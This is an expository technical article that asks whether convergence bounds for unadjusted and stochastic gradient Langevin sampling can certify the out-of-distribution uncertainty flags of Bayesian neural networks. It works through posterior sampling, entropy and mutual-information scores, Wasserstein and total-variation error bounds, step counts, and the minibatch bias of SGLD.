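# Do Langevin sampling guarantees certify the out-of-distribution flags of Bayesian neural networks?

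## Bayesian neural networks, uncertainty flags and Langevin sampling

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training looks for a single setting of the weights that fits the data. The Bayesian network averages the predictions from many settings, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data. If plausible settings give different predictions for an input, the training data did not determine the answer there. Engineers use that disagreement as a warning that the input may be unlike anything in the training set and that a person should look at it.

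Obtaining the plausible networks requires a sampling algorithm, and Langevin algorithms are a common choice. Mathematicians have proved precise theorems about how accurately these algorithms sample certain distributions. Inferring from those theorems that the warning is also accurate would take several steps, each of which requires some vocabulary.

### The posterior over weights

Write θ for the complete list of weights and D for the training set, which consists of N inputs xᵢ with their labels yᵢ. The prior p(θ) is a distribution over weights that the modeller picks before looking at the data. A Gaussian centred on zero is typical, and it has the same effect as the penalty on large weights in ordinary training. The likelihood p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to label y on input x. Bayes' rule multiplies the two into the posterior, the distribution over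 weights once the data are in:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The sign ∝ hides a normalising constant, an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which is out of reach for a network of any useful size. Langevin methods do without it. They need only the gradient of the potential,

U(θ) = −log p(θ) − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

which is the training loss summed over the data plus a term from the prior. The posterior density is then proportional to exp(−U(θ)), so weights with a low loss are probable and weights with a high loss are not. (Some papers multiply the loss by a factor β, the inverse temperature. With β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and a larger β concentrates it on the best-fitting weights.)

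For a new input x, the posterior predictive is the prediction averaged over the posterior. In practice T sampled networks stand in for the integral:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, θₜ)

In *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018) used Langevin samples of a handwritten-digit classifier to detect images that were not digits. Their smaller network had 79,510 weights, and each prediction was averaged over 200 sampled networks.

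### Uncertainty scores and the flag

An averaged prediction near fifty-fifty can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the input is ambiguous, like a blurred photograph that no further training would resolve. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the data don't determine which weights are right, in which case individual networks may make confident but conflicting predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that ought to matter for unfamiliar inputs.

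The predictive entropy mixes the two. Let pₜ(c) be the probability that sampled network t gives to class c, and p̄(c) the average over the T networks. Then

H[p̄] = −Σ p̄(c) log p̄(c), summed over the classes c.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, isolated the epistemic part with the mutual information between the label and the weights. They wanted to choose which examples to send for labelling, and looked for inputs where the average prediction is uncertain although the individual networks are sure. The score subtracts the average entropy of the single networks from the entropy of their average:

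MI = H[p̄] − (1/T) Σₜ H[pₜ]

The example below uses three sampled networks and two classes. Logarithms are to base 2, so a fair coin has entropy 1. The three middle columns show the probability each network assigns to class A.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Predictive entropy | Mean single-network entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
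| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Predictive entropy is the same for the ambiguous input and the disputed one, because the networks' predictions average one half for both. Mutual information is zero for the ambiguous input, where every network predicts one half, and 0.48 for the disputed input, where the predictions differ. Neither formula contains the training inputs, so if all three networks returned 0.95 on a picture of something absent from the training data, its scores would be the same as those of the clear input.

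The system flags an input x as uncertain if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t, and then rejects the input or passes it to a person. A threshold of 0.2 on mutual information flags only the disputed input, while a threshold of 0.5 on predictive entropy also flags the ambiguous one. Developers usually choose t on held-out data, balancing missed cases against false alarms.

In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum on magnetic resonance scans of cancer patients. They ran it 50 times per scan with random units switched off, a substitute for posterior sampling called Monte Carlo dropout that takes less computation. They used a threshold of 0.30 on predictive entropy to flag pixels for a clinician to check. For whole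 scans they used average mutual information, which completely separated the patients' scans from those of ten healthy volunteers, taken with a different scanner sequence. The warning would have been useful, because overlap with the hand-drawn prostate outline fell from 85.7% on the patients to 64.6% on the volunteers. However, the test was narrow, with only ten volunteers and one change of scanner settings.

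Langevin samples are also used to flag uncertainty. In 2025, *Non-parametric Bayesian deep learning approach for whole-body low-dose PET reconstruction* described a set of Langevin-sampled networks that reconstruct body scans taken with a reduced dose of radioactive tracer. Clinicians can use the spread of the networks' outputs at each pixel to see where the image is uncertain.

Such scores vary widely in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Bruno, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods by predictive entropy on networks trained on small photographs of objects and then shown house numbers. When the training photographs came from ten classes, a standard Langevin method scored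 97.66% and ordinary gradient training 98.30%. With a hundred classes, the figures were 72.51% and 71.96%. These baseline numbers come from experiments that Li and Zhang published in 2024. Changing the training set shifted AUROC by at least 25 points, while using the Langevin method instead of ordinary training changed it by less than one point. Object detection can be harder still. *Out-of-distribution Object Detection through Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled some of a standard detector's weights from an assumed Gaussian and reached only about 56% on driving scenes.

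### How Langevin algorithms draw the weights

The starting point is a process in continuous time, the Langevin diffusion:

dθ = −∇U(θ) dt + √2 dB

The first term moves the weights downhill on the potential U, as gradient descent does. The second is Brownian motion, continuous random noise that keeps the weights from settling at a minimum. Under mild conditions, the only distribution this process leaves unchanged has density proportional to exp(−U), which is the posterior.

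A computer has to take finite steps. The unadjusted Langevin algorithm (ULA) holds the gradient fixed for a step of size h and then recomputes it:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − h∇U(θₖ) + √(2h) Zₖ₊₁

where each Zₖ₊₁ is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. ULA approximates the diffusion, and the approximation has a price. As Durmus and Moulines (2016), in *High-dimensional Bayesian inference via the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, point out, the distribution into which the algorithm settles at a fixed step size usually differs from the target. The gap between the two is the asymptotic bias, and running the chain for longer does not remove it. An accept-or-reject test after each step would (hence "unadjusted" for the version without one), but the standard test has to evaluate the loss on the whole training set every time. For suitable targets, theorems bound ULA's total error after a finite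 number of steps.

Even without the test, ULA needs a gradient over all N training examples at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with an estimate from a random minibatch of b examples. The result, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − h ĝ(θₖ) + √(2h) Zₖ₊₁

ĝ(θ) = −∇log p(θ) − (N/b) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), summed over the minibatch.

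(Their step size ε equals 2h in this notation.) The factor N/b scales the minibatch sum up to the size of the full dataset. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 training images and minibatches of 100, so each minibatch sum was multiplied by 500. On average ĝ equals the true gradient, but any single estimate has some error, which adds a second source of noise that the diffusion does not contain. SGLD therefore approximates ULA, which itself approximates the diffusion.

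Welling and Teh dealt with both errors by shrinking the step size h towards zero. The deliberate noise in one step has variance 2h, while the minibatch error contributes a variance proportional to h². As h falls, the minibatch error becomes negligible by comparison, and so does the error from taking finite steps. The step size must not shrink too quickly, or the chain stalls before it reaches the probable weights, so they required the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. They acknowledge that the chain explores more and more slowly as its steps shrink. Wang and colleagues kept the step size fixed because that worked better in their experiments. This meant giving up the limiting argument and accepting some bias.

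All of this sampling takes place over weights, so each sample is a network. In the digit classifier, the chain moves through a space of 79,510 dimensions, one for each weight, while the training images have 784 pixels each. Some image generators also use Langevin steps, but their chains move through pixel space and produce pictures. A theorem on the accuracy of the weight chain is therefore about the distribution of networks and doesn't involve any new input.

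### Measuring closeness

Two distances recur in the theorems. The Wasserstein distance W2 pairs each draw X from a distribution μ with a draw Y from a distribution ν, in the way that keeps the pairs as close together as possible, and reports their root-mean-square separation:

W2(μ, ν) = ( inf E‖X − Y‖² )^½, with the infimum over all such pairings.

The total variation distance is the largest disagreement between μ and ν over the probability of any event A:

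TV(μ, ν) = sup |μ(A) − ν(A)|, with the supremum over all events A.

W2 can be small when TV is large, and vice versa. Suppose μ puts all its probability on one setting of the weights and ν puts all of it on a setting 0.001 away. Then W2 is 0.001, but TV is 1, its maximum. If ν instead has 99% of its probability at the same setting as μ and 1% at a point 100 units away, TV is 0.01 and W2 is 10. So a statement that the samples are "close" to the posterior means little unless one knows which distance it refers to.

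### What it would take to certify a flag

Here, certifying a flag means proving a bound on how often it errs, under conditions that someone can check for the network in use. A flag has two error rates. The miss rate is the probability that s(x) ≤ t when x is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlikely under the distribution that produced the training inputs, or outside its support. The false-alarm rate is the probability that s(x) > t when x comes from the training distribution. A condition such as "the potential curves upwards by at least 0.1 in every direction" is checkable if someone can verify it for that network, but "the step size is small enough" is not checkable because it doesn't specify a number.

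*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a 2026 study of spinal scans, reports that an uncertainty threshold of 0.52 identified unreliable outlines with a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 79.6%. The threshold therefore missed about 16% of the unreliable outlines and falsely flagged about 20% of the reliable ones. These measured error rates are useful to a hospital with similar patients and scanners, but they don't bound the errors on a different scanner, which is the situation an OOD flag is for. A bound on misses must also specify which OOD inputs it covers, and the definition of OOD is disputed.

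The argument that Langevin theorems certify the flag has four premises, which use two terms for the shape of the potential U. The target is strongly log-concave if U has curvature of at least some α > 0 in every direction at every point, so that U is a single bowl with no flat stretches. The target is smooth if the gradient of U changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved.

1. For a strongly log-concave, smooth target, the sampler that people actually run returns weights whose distribution is close to the target.
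2. That closeness carries over to the uncertainty score at every input.
3. A neural network's posterior is such a target, or near enough to one.
4. The exact posterior's score is high on OOD inputs.

Therefore the flag catches OOD inputs.

Parts of this appear in published work. Wang and colleagues recommend Markov chain methods, which include SGLD, because these methods sample from the true posterior in the limit. They add that a good Bayesian network should intuitively be less certain about OOD inputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, write that researchers use OOD detection mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, because an input from a distribution the model was not trained on is the clearest case of ignorance.

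The words "actually run" in premise 1 matter because a proof for one algorithm does not cover a modified version of it, and a published proof can be wrong. In *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025) examined samplers that adjust their own step sizes and had been published with convergence theorems. They showed that these samplers can be substantially biased even with full gradients and step sizes that shrink to zero.

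Suppose all four premises hold quantitatively. Premises 1 and 3 put the sampled weights close to the network's posterior, and premise 2 turns this into an error bound δ, so that at every input the score computed from the samples is within δ of the exact posterior's score. If premise 4 then guarantees an exact score above t + δ on every OOD input, the computed score exceeds t and the input is flagged. The bound δ depends on premise 2. If premise 4 fails, the exact posterior's score may itself be too low on an OOD input, and a better sampler would only reproduce that mistake more accurately.

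Even then, the conclusion covers only misses. A flag raised for every input would catch all the OOD ones but be useless. Bounding false alarms requires another premise alongside premise 4, that the exact score stays below t − δ on all, or nearly all, familiar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) state both parts of the assumption in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*: the networks that the posterior favours must agree on familiar inputs and disagree on OOD ones. They add that Bayesian inference does not generally ensure this.

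## What the error bounds for log-concave targets prove

Premise 1 holds that the sampler returns weights distributed almost like the target, provided that the target is strongly log-concave and smooth. For ULA with full gradients this is a theorem, and mathematicians have sharpened it several times since 2017. The assumption fits on one line:

αI ≤ ∇²U(θ) ≤ LI for every θ.

Here ∇²U is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the potential in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. So the curvature always lies between α and L, and the ratio κ = L/α is the condition number. The condition number is 1 for a round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley.

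The assumed lower bound on curvature, α, makes the influence of the chain's starting point fade. The algorithm holds the gradient fixed during each step, and the assumed upper bound, L, limits how inaccurate that gradient can become.

### A Gaussian target, worked exactly

Take a single weight with potential U(θ) = αθ²/2, so that the target is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α. The gradient is αθ, and the ULA step becomes

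θₖ₊₁ = (1 − αh)θₖ + √(2h) Zₖ₊₁.

Each step shrinks the current value by the factor 1 − αh and adds noise of variance 2h. The chain settles at the variance v where shrinkage and noise balance, v = (1 − αh)²v + 2h, which gives

v = 1/(α(1 − αh/2)).

This variance is slightly more than 1/α, so ULA samples from a distribution that is too wide. With α = 1 and h = 0.1, the variance is 1.053 instead of 1.

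The textbook *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of error. Mixing error comes from the starting point and shrinks with more iterations. A chain started at x has mean (1 − αh)ᵏx after k steps, so at h = 0.1 less than 1% of x is left after 44 steps. Discretization bias is the asymptotic bias introduced earlier, which in this example is the excess variance. Halving h roughly halves this bias but also roughly doubles the number of steps needed to shrink the mixing error by a given factor, and all the bounds below involve this trade-off.

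If the step size h is 2/α or more, the factor 1 − αh has size at least 1 and the chain never converges. With many weights, the steepest direction sets this limit, so h must stay below 2/L. The influence of the starting point fades most slowly in the shallowest direction, where it takes around 1/(αh) steps. Even with h as large as 1/L, this is L/α = κ steps, which is why narrow valleys are slow to sample.

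### The coupling proof

When the target is not Gaussian, v has no formula. *Further and stronger analogy between sampling and optimization* (Dalalyan, 2017) bounds the error with a synchronous coupling, in which two processes run on the same random numbers and the proof tracks the distance between them.

Start with two ULA chains, θ and θ′, that begin at different points and receive the same noise vector at every step. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the noise:

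θ′ₖ₊₁ − θₖ₊₁ = (θ′ₖ − θₖ) − h(∇U(θ′ₖ) − ∇U(θₖ)).

The difference between the two gradients equals the gap between the chains multiplied by the average curvature along the line joining them. That curvature lies between α and L, so each step multiplies the gap by factors between 1 − hL and 1 − hα. If h ≤ 2/(α + L), none of these factors exceeds 1 − αh in absolute value, so the gap shrinks by at least a fraction αh per step, wherever the chains started. With αh = 0.01, the gap is at least a hundred times smaller after 459 steps.

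Now replace θ′ with the exact Langevin diffusion Y, started from a random draw from the target. The diffusion leaves the target unchanged, so Y has exactly the right distribution at every later time, and the distance from θ to Y bounds the sampler's error. Feed both processes the same Brownian motion and write Δₖ for the gap after k steps. Then

Δₖ₊₁ = Δₖ − h(∇U(Yₖₕ) − ∇U(θₖ)) − Vₖ,

where Vₖ is the integral of ∇U(Yₜ) − ∇U(Yₖₕ) over the time interval from kh to (k+1)h. The part before Vₖ contracts by 1 − αh, as it did for two ULA chains. Vₖ appears because the diffusion updates its gradient continuously and ULA does not.

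Smoothness keeps Vₖ small because the gradient changes by at most L times the distance Y moves. After time t within the step, noise has moved Y by about √(2td), where d is the number of weights. The resulting gradient changes accumulate over a step of length h to an error of order Lh√(hd). Dalalyan's exact bound on the root-mean-square error, which also covers the downhill drift, is 1.82Lh√(hd).

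It remains to add up the steps. Each step contributes a fresh error of at most that size and shrinks all earlier errors by 1 − αh, so the total never exceeds one step's error times 1 + (1 − αh) + (1 − αh)² + … = 1/(αh). Writing μₖ for the distribution of θₖ and π for the target, the result is

W2(μₖ, π) ≤ (1 − αh)ᵏ W2(μ₀, π) + 1.82κ√(hd).

W2 is the smallest distance over all pairings of the two distributions, so the distance under this pairing is at least W2. The first term is the mixing error, and the second bounds the asymptotic bias.

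The same inequality gives the standard theorem on gradient descent as a limiting case. Dalalyan multiplies the potential by an inverse temperature β and takes the step h = 1/(βL). As β grows, the target shrinks to a point at the minimum of U, and both the noise in the update and the bias term go to zero. In this limit, each gradient descent step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 1 − 1/κ. Optimization therefore needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) to reach accuracy ε, while sampling needs on the order of d/ε² steps under this bound, because h must be small to limit the bias.

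### Tighter bounds on the bias, 2017 to 2026

In the Gaussian example, halving the step size halves the bias, but Dalalyan's bound on the bias falls only in proportion to √h, so there was room for improvement. In their high-dimensional study, Durmus and Moulines had obtained a bound of the same order, κ√(hd), with larger constants. In a test case with α = 4 and L = 5, Dalalyan's bound required less than a fifth as many steps as theirs.

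*Analysis of Langevin Monte Carlo via convex optimization* (Durmus, Majewski and Miasojedow, 2018) improved the dependence on κ by treating ULA as an optimizer over probability distributions. The objective is the free energy, which is the average of U minus the entropy. The free energy of any distribution μ exceeds the minimum by exactly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of μ from the target, which is zero only when the two agree. The gradient part of a ULA step lowers the average of U and the noise part raises the entropy, so proofs from convex optimization carry over. They show that the bias is at most √(2κhd), which has √κ where the earlier bound had κ.

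Both bounds depend on L, the largest curvature of U in any direction at any point. Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2026), in *Improved guarantees for Langevin Monte Carlo with average smoothness*, point out that ULA adds equally strong noise to every coordinate, so the average increase in U that the noise causes depends on the average curvature over coordinates. They return to synchronous coupling and obtain a bias bound of √((κₐᵥ + 1)hd/2), where κₐᵥ is the average coordinate-wise curvature bound divided by α. The largest curvature still limits the step size, which must satisfy h ≤ 1/L.

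The difference can be large when inputs are correlated. Suppose the Hessian of a thousand-weight Gaussian target has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its curvature is 1 in 999 directions and 1,001 in the remaining one, so κ = 1,001, but the average over coordinates is 2. For a typical error per weight of a tenth of a standard deviation, Dalalyan and Karagulyan's formula requires about 1,000 steps times a logarithm, while the 2018 bound requires about 480,000 times the same logarithm. Regression models with strongly correlated inputs have targets of this shape. For one family of them, Dalalyan and Karagulyan show that L grows like the number of data points times the number of weights, while the average curvature grows only with the number of data points.

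A bias proportional to h was already known for potentials whose third derivatives are bounded. In August 2026, Pedrotti and Whalley (2026), in *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm*, proved it from the curvature assumption alone. For h ≤ 1/L,

bias ≤ 6h√(κLd).

Their proof uses the same coupling and the same one-step errors Vₖ, but adds the errors differently. Dalalyan's sum allows for the worst case, in which every step errs in the same direction, but the errors largely cancel. The diffusion Y starts in its stationary distribution, so the gradient along Y has the same distribution at the end of a step as at the beginning, and Vₖ has mean zero.

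To use this, Pedrotti and Whalley split each one-step error into two parts. The first is the change over the step in g, a fixed function of the position. When these changes are summed over many steps, the intermediate values of g cancel, leaving only the difference between its final and initial values. The second part has mean zero given everything that happened before the step. These errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk, so the sum of k of them is of order √k rather than k.

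Contraction shrinks old errors before new ones can cancel them, which complicates the sum, but the orders of magnitude are easy to check. Only errors from about the last 1/(αh) steps still matter. Dalalyan multiplied the one-step error Lh√(hd) by 1/(αh) and got κ√(hd). With random-walk growth, the multiplier is only 1/√(αh), which gives Lh√(hd)/√(αh) = h√(κLd).

The following table compares the four bounds on the same task, with d = 1,000 weights, κ = 100 and a total error of ε = 0.1 in units explained below. It assumes that the average curvature equals the maximum, which is the worst case for Dalalyan and Karagulyan's bound. Every entry omits a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting point.

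| Source | Bound on the bias in W2 | Sufficient steps, before the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Dalalyan | 1.82κ√(hd) | 14 billion |
| Durmus and colleagues | √(2κhd) | 48 million |
| Dalalyan and Karagulyan | √((κₐᵥ + 1)hd/2) | 6.1 million |
| Pedrotti and Whalley | 6h√(κLd) | 380,000 |

The algorithm is the same in every row, so a chain of 380,000 steps (times the logarithm) was just as accurate in 2017, although nobody could prove it then. The figures are numbers of steps proven to be sufficient, and a shorter run may also be accurate enough. The bounds now have less room for improvement. Pedrotti and Whalley note that exact calculations for Gaussian targets rule out any better dependence on h or d in the bias, and that the number of steps must grow in proportion to κ.

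### Counting the steps

W2 has the units of the weights themselves, so an accuracy of 0.1 means nothing until one knows how wide the posterior is. Pedrotti and Whalley therefore multiply by √α. No direction of a strongly log-concave target has a standard deviation above 1/√α, and √α·W2 measures the error in multiples of that width. To bring √α·W2 below ε, for ε small enough that the bias dictates the step size, they take

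h = ε/(12L√d), with k ≥ κ · (12√d/ε) · log(1 + 2√α·W2(μ₀, π̂)/ε),

where π̂ is the distribution in which ULA settles.

With d = 1,000, κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the factor before the logarithm is 100 × 12 × 31.6/0.1, or about 380,000. A chain started at the posterior mean is at most √d = 31.6 scaled units from the target, so the logarithm is about 6.5 and the total is about 2.4 million steps. For a million weights with the same κ and ε, the factor rises to 12 million, the logarithm to 9.9 and the total to about 119 million steps. Each step needs the gradient over the whole training set, so the chain makes about 119 million passes through the data, compared with 100 passes for training a network for 100 epochs.

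However, the error limit in this example is strict. It allows all the weights together an error of a tenth of one standard deviation, which for a million weights is an average of one ten-thousandth each. Dalalyan and Karagulyan let the permitted error grow with √d, so that ε describes the typical error per weight. Under that limit, with ε = 0.1 and κ = 100, Pedrotti and Whalley's formula gives about 37,000 steps from the posterior mean and Dalalyan and Karagulyan's gives about 19,000. Dalalyan and Karagulyan also give a schedule of shrinking steps that removes the logarithm and lowers the count to 10,035. None of these three figures depends on d. A million-weight posterior may therefore take ten thousand steps or a hundred million, depending on how small the total error must be. That in turn depends on how sensitive the uncertainty score is to errors in the weights.

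Chen, Pedrotti and Whalley (October 2026) show in *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models* that the W2 bias is at least of order h√(αd) even for Gaussian targets, which explains where the factor √d comes from. In the example with α = 1 and h = 0.1, each weight's standard deviation is too large by 0.026. W2 is 0.82 for a thousand independent weights of this kind and 26 for a million, although the error in each weight is the same.

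Chen and colleagues therefore measure the error in the worst single direction, a distance that controls the posterior mean and any small number of weighted sums of the parameters. For Gaussian targets, the bias in this distance is at most of order h√L, whatever the dimension d. They also study models with a Gaussian prior in which each data point contributes a smooth, strongly convex function of one weighted sum of the parameters. For these models, about √N/ε steps suffice when the number of data points N is below d, and about 1/ε suffice when N exceeds d². When N is close to d, the number of steps can grow like √d/ε, and they construct an example in which it does. In their simulations of logistic regression with 20 weights, the error in the posterior mean is also largest when N and d are similar.

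### Bounds in total variation

In *Non-asymptotic convergence analysis for the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, Durmus and Moulines (2015) bound the total variation distance by comparing the probabilities of entire paths. Synchronous coupling does not bound it directly, because the two chains get ever closer without meeting, and total variation does not depend on how close they are.

The proof compares the final stretch of a ULA run, lasting time T, with the exact diffusion started from the same point. If T is long enough, the diffusion ends close to the target wherever it started, so the remaining error is the difference between ULA and the diffusion over that stretch. Girsanov's theorem compares the probability of a path under two processes with the same noise and different drifts. Here it bounds the KL divergence between ULA and the diffusion by a quarter of the squared difference in their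 gradients, integrated over time. By smoothness, each step contributes about L²dh²/4. The T/h steps together contribute about L²Tdh/4, which Pinsker's inequality turns into a total variation distance of order L√(Tdh). Bringing that below ε requires h of order ε²/(L²Td), so the number of steps grows like d/ε².

For potentials that are convex everywhere and strongly convex between distant points, Durmus and Moulines prove a bound on the number of steps that grows as d·log d with the dimension d and, up to logarithmic factors, as 1/ε² with the error ε. Durmus and colleagues later obtained d/ε² by treating sampling as an optimization problem. For a standard Gaussian, Durmus and Moulines calculate directly that about √d·log d steps are enough, but they caution that this example does not show that the general bound can be improved.

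### When the lower curvature bound is zero

A target is weakly log-concave if U is convex but α may be zero, so U can have arbitrarily little curvature in places. When α = 0, the contraction factor 1 − αh is 1. Two chains with the same noise then do not drift apart, but they need not get closer, and the sum 1/(αh) in the coupling proof is infinite.

*Bounding the error of discretized Langevin algorithms for non-strongly log-concave targets* (Dalalyan, Karagulyan and Riou-Durand, 2019) restores the curvature by adding a small quadratic a‖θ‖²/2 to the potential, which has the same effect as a tighter Gaussian prior. ULA then samples a slightly altered target for which the usual theorems hold. The error bound adds the mixing error, the discretization error, and the distance between the altered target and the original. A larger a speeds up mixing and shrinks the discretization error, but it moves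 the target further from the original. With the best choice of a, reaching error ε in W2 takes on the order of κd²/ε⁶ steps, where ε is now relative to the overall spread of the target and κ is L times the mean square size of a weight.

The constants are so large that with d = 1,000, κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10²¹ steps. A strongly log-concave target needed only tens of thousands for the same relative accuracy. Dalalyan and colleagues say that their constants are far too large to be useful in practice and call finding better ones an open problem.

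The loss is milder in total variation. Durmus and Moulines proved a bound that requires on the order of d⁵ steps in the convex case, compared with d·log d when there is strong curvature between distant points. Durmus and colleagues reduced the number for the convex case to d³/ε⁴ for a chain started at the minimum of U, and to d/ε⁴ for one started close to the target. These guarantees apply to a sample picked at random from the chain's history, not to its last state.

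### What the user has to know

To turn any of these theorems into a number of steps, one needs values for α, L and the starting distance. In logistic regression all three can be had with pen and paper. Suppose there are two classes, 1,000 weights, a standard Gaussian prior and 10,000 training inputs, each scaled to length 1. The Hessian is

∇²U(θ) = I + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class A on input i. The product pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is never negative and never exceeds 1/4, and the largest eigenvalue of Σxᵢxᵢᵀ is at most the sum of the squared lengths, 10,000. So α = 1 and L ≤ 2,501, which makes κ at most 2,501.

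The starting distance is harder, because it involves the unknown posterior. For a fixed start θ₀, its square is the squared distance from θ₀ to the posterior mean plus the posterior's total variance. Dalalyan gives a substitute that anyone can compute when U is never negative:

W2(μ₀, π)² ≤ (2/α)(U(θ₀) + d).

With all weights at zero, the logistic model gives each class probability one half, so U(θ₀) = 10,000 × log 2 = 6,931 and the starting distance is at most 126. With ε = 0.1, Pedrotti and Whalley's formula then guarantees the result after about 74 million steps.

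An error in the starting distance has little effect because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of that distance. Overestimating the distance ten-thousandfold roughly doubles the number of steps. Errors in the curvature limits α and L matter much more. Underestimating α by a factor of ten multiplies the number of steps by ten. Overestimating α or underestimating L voids the guarantee, and this may not be detectable from the chain itself.

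Measuring the curvature along the chain cannot verify the assumption, because the assumption must hold at every point in the space, including those the chain never visits. In the logistic example, the data may add a great deal of curvature near the posterior mean, but far from the mean the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) falls to zero and only the prior's curvature is left. The certified α is therefore 1 however many data points there are, while the certified L keeps growing with them. The certified κ grows as a result, although Dalalyan remarks that in typical statistical problems α and L both grow in proportion to the number of data points, which would keep κ moderate.

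The theorems also assume that every step uses the full gradient. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) points out that with minibatch estimates, the chain may converge to a distribution that differs from both the target and the one ULA would reach.

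## What changes when gradients come from minibatches

Engineers who sample neural network weights usually run SGLD rather than ULA. At common step sizes, SGLD's samples can be far from the posterior even when the posterior is a one-dimensional Gaussian, so premise 1 can fail on the kind of target it describes.

### Two sources of noise

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, calculated exactly the distribution that SGLD settles into for a model whose only parameter, θ, is the mean of Gaussian data. Suppose the data have variance 1 and the prior is too weak to matter. Each example xᵢ then adds a term (θ − xᵢ)²/2, with curvature 1, to the potential U. Together the N examples give U a curvature of N, so the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/N.

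Because the curvature grows with N, practitioners usually set the step size to h = η/N for some fixed η. Let θ now stand for the distance from the mode, the point where U is lowest. One SGLD step is then

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₖ + minibatch noise + √(2η/N) Zₖ₊₁.

The injected noise has variance 2η/N. Let v be the variance of the single-example gradients at the mode. The average gradient over a minibatch of b examples, picked at random with replacement, then has variance v/b. SGLD multiplies this average by N to estimate the full gradient and by η/N to take the step. The factors of N cancel, so the minibatch noise has variance η²v/b.

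More data therefore shrink the injected noise but leave the minibatch noise as it was. The chain settles at the variance where the shrinkage by 1 − η balances both:

sampled variance = (1/N + ηv/(2b)) / (1 − η/2).

Here 1/N is the posterior variance, ηv/(2b) comes from the minibatches, and the divisor is the discretization error that ULA also has.

Take N = 50,000, b = 500 and η = 0.1, with v = 1 because the data have variance 1. The injected noise has variance 0.000004 per step and the minibatch noise 0.00002, five times as much. The sampled variance is 0.000126 and the posterior's is 0.00002, so SGLD overstates the variance by a factor of 6.3. ULA with the same step size would overstate it by a factor of 1.05. (In most models there is also multiplicative noise, a part of the gradient error that grows with the distance from the mode. It is zero here because every example has the same curvature.)

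The next table gives the standard deviation of the samples, multiplied by 1,000, as the dataset grows with b and η fixed. The last column is for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary training algorithm, which makes the same update without the injected noise.

| N | Posterior | ULA | SGLD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 14.14 | 14.51 | 17.77 | 10.26 |
| 50,000 | 4.47 | 4.59 | 11.24 | 10.26 |
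| 500,000 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 10.36 | 10.26 |

With 500,000 examples, SGLD's samples are about seven times as spread out as the posterior. Nearly all of this spread comes from the batch size and the step size, so leaving out the injected noise would hardly change the samples.

### The bias does not shrink with more data

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved that the pattern holds more widely. They assume that every example's loss is convex with bounded higher derivatives, that the curvature of U grows at least in proportion to N, and that the step size is η/N with a fixed batch size. Under these conditions, the W2 distance between ULA's stationary distribution and the posterior shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2), and so does the distance between the stationary distributions of SGLD and SGD. But in one-dimensional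 Bayesian linear regression, the distance between SGLD's stationary distribution and the posterior stays above a positive constant however large N becomes.

This lower bound holds because two distributions are at least as far apart in W2 as two Gaussians with the same means and variances. In the regression example, SGLD has the right mean, so the W2 distance is at least the difference between the standard deviations, and minibatch noise keeps SGLD's standard deviation from going to zero.

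The posterior's width also shrinks like N^(−1/2), so ULA's error is a roughly constant fraction of that width, 2.6% in the table. SGLD's error relative to that width grows like √N.

Brosse and colleagues checked the theory on a logistic regression with two weights and between 100 and 100,000 simulated examples. The distance between the average of ULA's samples and the mode shrank in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, while the averages for SGLD and SGD levelled off at a constant distance from the mode. So in models more complex than the Gaussian one, the mean can be wrong as well as the variance.

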